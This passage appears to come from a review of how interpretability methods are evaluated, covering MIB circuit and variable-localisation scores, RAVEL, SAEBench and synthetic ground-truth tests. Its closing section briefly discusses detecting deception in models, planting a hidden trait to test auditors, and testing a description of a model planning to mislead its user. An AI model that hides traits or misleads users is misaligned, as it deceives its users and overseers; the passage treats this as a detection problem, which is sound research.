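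The list of possible concepts is also much longer for language models. Network Dissection had about 1,200 concepts for a layer of 256 units. The most reliable probing test that Chanin examined has 113 labelled datasets, while the study's main SAE, for the language model Gemma-2-2B, has about 65,000 latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) concede in *SAEBench* that reliable labels exist for only a small part of what a language model represents.

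Finally, a language model is much larger than a network with a planted circuit and performs many tasks instead of one. Size alone makes some methods impractical. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, intervening on every connection separately was feasible only for the two smallest natural models.

### Measuring circuits without a known answer

MIB scores the same methods on one planted model and on natural ones, so it tests fairly directly whether rankings carry over. The natural models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

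One of MIB's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Each prompt has a counterpart with a different answer. In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, for instance, changing who gives the drink from John to Mary changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". The researchers keep the connections in a proposed circuit $C$ and give all the others the activations they have on the counterpart. They then measure the margin $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full network $N$ and with an empty circuit:

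$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model has a margin of 4 points in favor of "Mary". Replacing every connection makes it behave as it would on the counterpart, with a margin of −4. A circuit with a margin of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the margin for the right answer.

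Methods rank connections, so they can produce a circuit of any size. The MIB team measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and plotted it as a curve. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD), rewards circuits that behave like the full model:

$$CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

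Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. A CMD of 0 is perfect. With these ten sizes, a method that recovered nothing until it included the whole network would score 0.75, as random rankings did on GPT-2. A method whose circuits matched the model from 2% of connections upwards would score about 0.015, and one whose circuits needed 5% would score about 0.035. A tiny difference in CMD can therefore matter a great deal to someone reading a circuit.

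### Rankings on planted and natural models

The planted model performs IOI, and the team trained it the same way as the InterpBench models. Because they knew its circuit, they could score methods by AUROC instead of CMD. The next table shows these scores beside the CMD scores for the same task in two natural models.

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
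|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned replacement activations | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterpart activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
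| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Information flow routes selects components whose output resembles the input of a later one, without intervening on the model. It ties with one version of EAP-IG on the planted model, at 0.71, but does far worse on GPT-2, where its distance is 0.42 against 0.03. On Llama-3.1, its distance for the same task is 0.83, which is worse than random. By contrast, exact edge patching, which intervenes on each connection in turn, scores below random on the planted model but has the lowest distance of any method on GPT-2.

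Across the ten methods (leaving out the random ranking), the rank correlation between scores on the planted model and scores on GPT-2 is −0.03. It rises to 0.35 without exact patching. The MIB paper does not report these correlations, but they can be calculated from its scores by averaging tied ranks. On their own, they suggest that how well a method does on the planted model predicts very little about how well it does on natural models.

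For Qwen-2.5, however, the same calculation gives a correlation with the planted model of 0.65 on IOI and 0.55 on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 on IOI is only 0.47, although the task and the score are the same. The planted model's results therefore predicted the ranking of methods on Qwen-2.5 somewhat better than GPT-2's results did. With only ten methods, a single one can change these correlations a lot, but GPT-2 may be the outlier.

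The scores also differ. AUROC, used on the planted model, measures whether a method ranks the planted connections above the others, while CMD measures whether the circuit preserves behaviour, which several different circuits might do. The two versions of EAP that use average or learned activations do well on the planted model, but CMD puts them at a disadvantage because it tests every circuit with counterpart activations, which favours methods that used those activations to find the circuit. Calculating CMD for the planted model too would help to separate the effect of the score from that of the network.

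The result for exact patching on the planted model, an AUROC of 0.28, is suspicious. The MIB team suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, but random noise should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. ACDC, which also intervenes on one connection at a time, did very well on other InterpBench models.

Another possible explanation is that the planted answer is partly wrong. For their own IOI model, Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the circuit to a whole layer, without requiring every attention head in the layer to take part. If MIB's model was built the same way, some of its "true" connections may carry no information, and a method that correctly ranked them low would lose points. With only one planted model, we can't tell whether this is specific to that model.

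### Whether failure on an easy model predicts failure on a large one

Gupta and colleagues accept that success on InterpBench may not carry over to larger models, but they argue that a method that can't find InterpBench's circuits won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. If they are right, testing methods on a small network with planted circuits would screen out bad ones using little compute.

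Node patching fits this claim because it scores poorly on the planted model and on most natural ones. Exact patching on GPT-2 appears to be a counterexample, as does plain EAP. Plain EAP did badly on the InterpBench models in 2024, but in MIB, with counterpart activations, it comes within 0.01 of the best distance on GPT-2 and ties for the best on Llama-3.1 for IOI. A low CMD doesn't prove that a method found the true circuit, so a defender of the claim could dismiss these results, but by that reasoning no result on a natural model could refute the claim.

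The small gradients of the InterpBench models may handicap EAP in a way that an ordinary language model would not, so the argument may be wrong to assume that a small planted network is easier in every respect. A failure should carry over to language models when its cause is also present in them. For example, node patching can't distinguish between the connections that leave a component, whatever the network. Researchers should therefore find out why a method failed a planted test before rejecting it.

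*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores of several existing methods and got the best area under the curve on GPT-2, 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training examples. This gave very low distances on IOI (0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5) but a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where plain EAP had reached 0.09.

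The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the same task, its method had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching had worsened similarly, from 0.02 to 0.49. So rankings can change between two natural models as well as between a planted model and a natural one. The competition's results include no planted-model scores for the new methods, so they don't show whether a planted test would have predicted these differences.

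### Finding a variable inside a language model

In MIB's other track, a method searches a model's activations for a variable from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 in 30 + 47 = 77. If the method has found the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

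Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. With $H$ for the hypothesis, $N$ for the network, $b$ for the base input and $s$ for the source of the swapped value,

$$IIA = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of input pairs, $X$ is the variable in the hypothesis and $\Pi$ is the part of the activations that supposedly encodes it. This uses the same swaps as the training of the InterpBench models, but here they test a network that already exists.

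The methods differ in how they choose $\Pi$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activations by gradient descent, so that swapping along them has the predicted effect. Masking keeps an existing set of features and learns which to swap. The features can be raw neurons (the individual numbers in the activations), principal components or SAE latents. The baseline is to swap the whole vector. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

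| Method | Position of the right option, colour questions | Position of the right option, science questions | Continent of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Masking, neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Masking, principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Masking, SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
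| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the same kind of swap that the test uses. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer because the same masking procedure selects both. Neurons had the higher average in all 16 combinations of model, task and variable that included SAEs. In their best layers, SAE latents led in three of the 16, by only a point.

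Other evidence in favour of SAEs seems to contradict this, but it comes from testing how well they predict concepts rather than how well they control them. Karvonen and colleagues found that small groups of latents from their SAEs predict labelled concepts significantly better than the same number of raw neurons. They used Gemma-2-2B, which is also one of MIB's models.

SAEs are also at a disadvantage in swaps because they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the MIB team left the unreconstructed remainder as it was for the base input. If part of the variable is in that remainder, swapping latents can't transfer it. This is a limitation of SAEs, not a flaw in the test, but it means a low score doesn't show that the latents are meaningless.

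The carry results show how easily a hypothesis can mislead. DAS appeared to find the carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 when the two sums in each pair differed mainly in whether there was a carry, but it failed completely with randomly chosen pairs. The MIB team think it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the first kind of pair. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance throughout. The models may not add by carrying the one, so a method that finds no carry variable may be right.

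### Changing one fact about a city

The continent column in the table above comes from a test in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The test directly addresses the problem that one word can carry several concepts. Its data cover 3,552 cities, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and each kind of entity has at least four attributes.

Suppose a method claims to have found the part of the activations at "Paris" that encodes the continent. The researchers replace that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. Asked for the continent of Paris, the model should now answer "Asia", and asked what people in Paris speak, it should still answer "French". *Cause* is the share of intended changes that occur, and *Iso* is the share of other answers that stay the same. The final score is their average:

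$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The table shows this score in per cent for Llama2-7B, first for cities and other entities that were not in the methods' training data, then for new wordings of the questions.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Masking, neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
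| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, provided the model had answered correctly to begin with, because none of the intended changes would occur but all the other answers would stay the same. The SAE's 48.6% therefore isn't evidence of useful separation, and even ordinary DAS scores only a few points above that baseline. The multi-task version does better because its training also penalises changes to the other attributes.

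The same caution applies to MIB's version of the test, where half of the questions concern the attribute being changed. When that attribute was a city's country, SAE latents in Gemma-2 averaged 49%, neurons 53% and DAS 57%.

However, perfect separation may not be possible, because the model may not store every attribute separately. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so this shared difficulty probably comes from the model rather than the methods.

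In the shared task, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions. Both versions of its method raised average accuracy from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. In that case, the method itself would have learned the task, as powerful probes did when they memorised random tags. The simpler version didn't improve on DAS for the carry (53% against 54%), which is slightly reassuring, since a method that could find any variable should have found the carry too. Applying both versions to a planted network that lacks the variable would be a proper control.

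### Scores for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench has eight scores for SAEs trained on language models. They cover reconstruction, how well another language model can describe the latents, how well latents detect labelled concepts, and how well researchers can remove or change one concept without affecting others. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

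One of the eight scores measures feature absorption, which dense labels can miss if they don't cover the right exceptions. An SAE latent may seem to represent words that start with S but fail to activate on a few of them because more specific latents activate instead. This lets the SAE use fewer latents per word, which its training rewards, but it makes the latent's obvious description wrong.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed the activations less well than some other designs. They had also matched the true features best on SynthSAEBench, so the synthetic ranking agrees with the language model results in this case. The agreement isn't fully independent, because SynthSAEBench arranges many of its features in hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn. On Pythia-160M, their advantage in removing a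 spurious correlation disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents the relevant concepts, such as professions, only weakly.

Large dictionaries also had problems with both images and text. For most designs, larger dictionaries reconstructed Gemma-2's activations better but showed more absorption and removed spurious correlations less well. Similarly, Klotz and colleagues found that many large dictionaries responded poorly to image edits. The two results involve different data and scores, so they offer some support for the idea that large dictionaries divide concepts too finely in both settings.

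How much this means depends on whether the scores are reliable. Chanin's tests on synthetic activations had cast doubt on Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). Chanin then looked for signs of the same faults on Gemma-2-2B by checking whether the scores improved as SAEs trained, as good scores generally should. This check doesn't require knowing the model's true features. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. At its standard setting of ten latents, SCR fell for two of four SAEs.

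The two scores are also noisy. When Chanin ran the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, TPP with 50 latents averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. Probing with five latents on the 113 datasets averaged 0.800, and the difference needed was only 0.008.

So the synthetic test correctly predicted which scores would cause trouble on a real language model. This is the best evidence for any of the three forms of transfer, although it comes from one language model. A score's reliability doesn't always carry over even between synthetic datasets. SCR's correlation with the true quality of the SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 as Chanin varied the synthetic model.

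Good results carry over less reliably than bad ones. Chanin stresses that a score that passes every check may still be wrong on language models. Synthetic activations can't test RAVEL or automatic descriptions of latents, because both need real text. Small differences were hard to detect even with the better scores. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between them that clearly stood out from noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

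### Concepts that nobody can define precisely

All of these tests require someone to specify the right answer. That is possible for the country a city is in, a carried digit or a circuit written as a program. It is much harder for a goal or an intention to deceive, because people disagree about what would count as one inside a network. One objection is that ground truth is therefore available only for concepts we can already define, and a method might do well on all of those concepts but fail on the ones that matter most for safety.

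The objection is strong against tests that match features to names, since nobody can label examples of a concept without some definition of it. It is weaker against tests of cause and effect, such as MIB's faithfulness curve, which tests whether a circuit behaves like the full model and doesn't require anyone to name what a component does. But a circuit can pass that test while the researcher's description of it is wrong, so claims about meaning still need definitions.

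Researchers could also train a language model to have a hidden trait, such as a preference for certain answers, and test whether people who don't know the trait can discover it with a given method. The model could be far larger than those in InterpBench and keep its other abilities. With ordinary training, however, researchers would know only how the model should behave, not how it represents the trait. Forcing it to use a chosen mechanism might make the model unrealistic.

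The same difficulty applies to tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences, because no dataset lists the correct sentence for each activation. Swaps like RAVEL's could test part of such a description. If researchers change the continent information at "Paris" from Europe to Asia, the description should change to Asia too but still mention French. Researchers would need a different test for a description of the model as planning to mislead its user, such as checking whether removing the supposed plan changes the model's later behavior.
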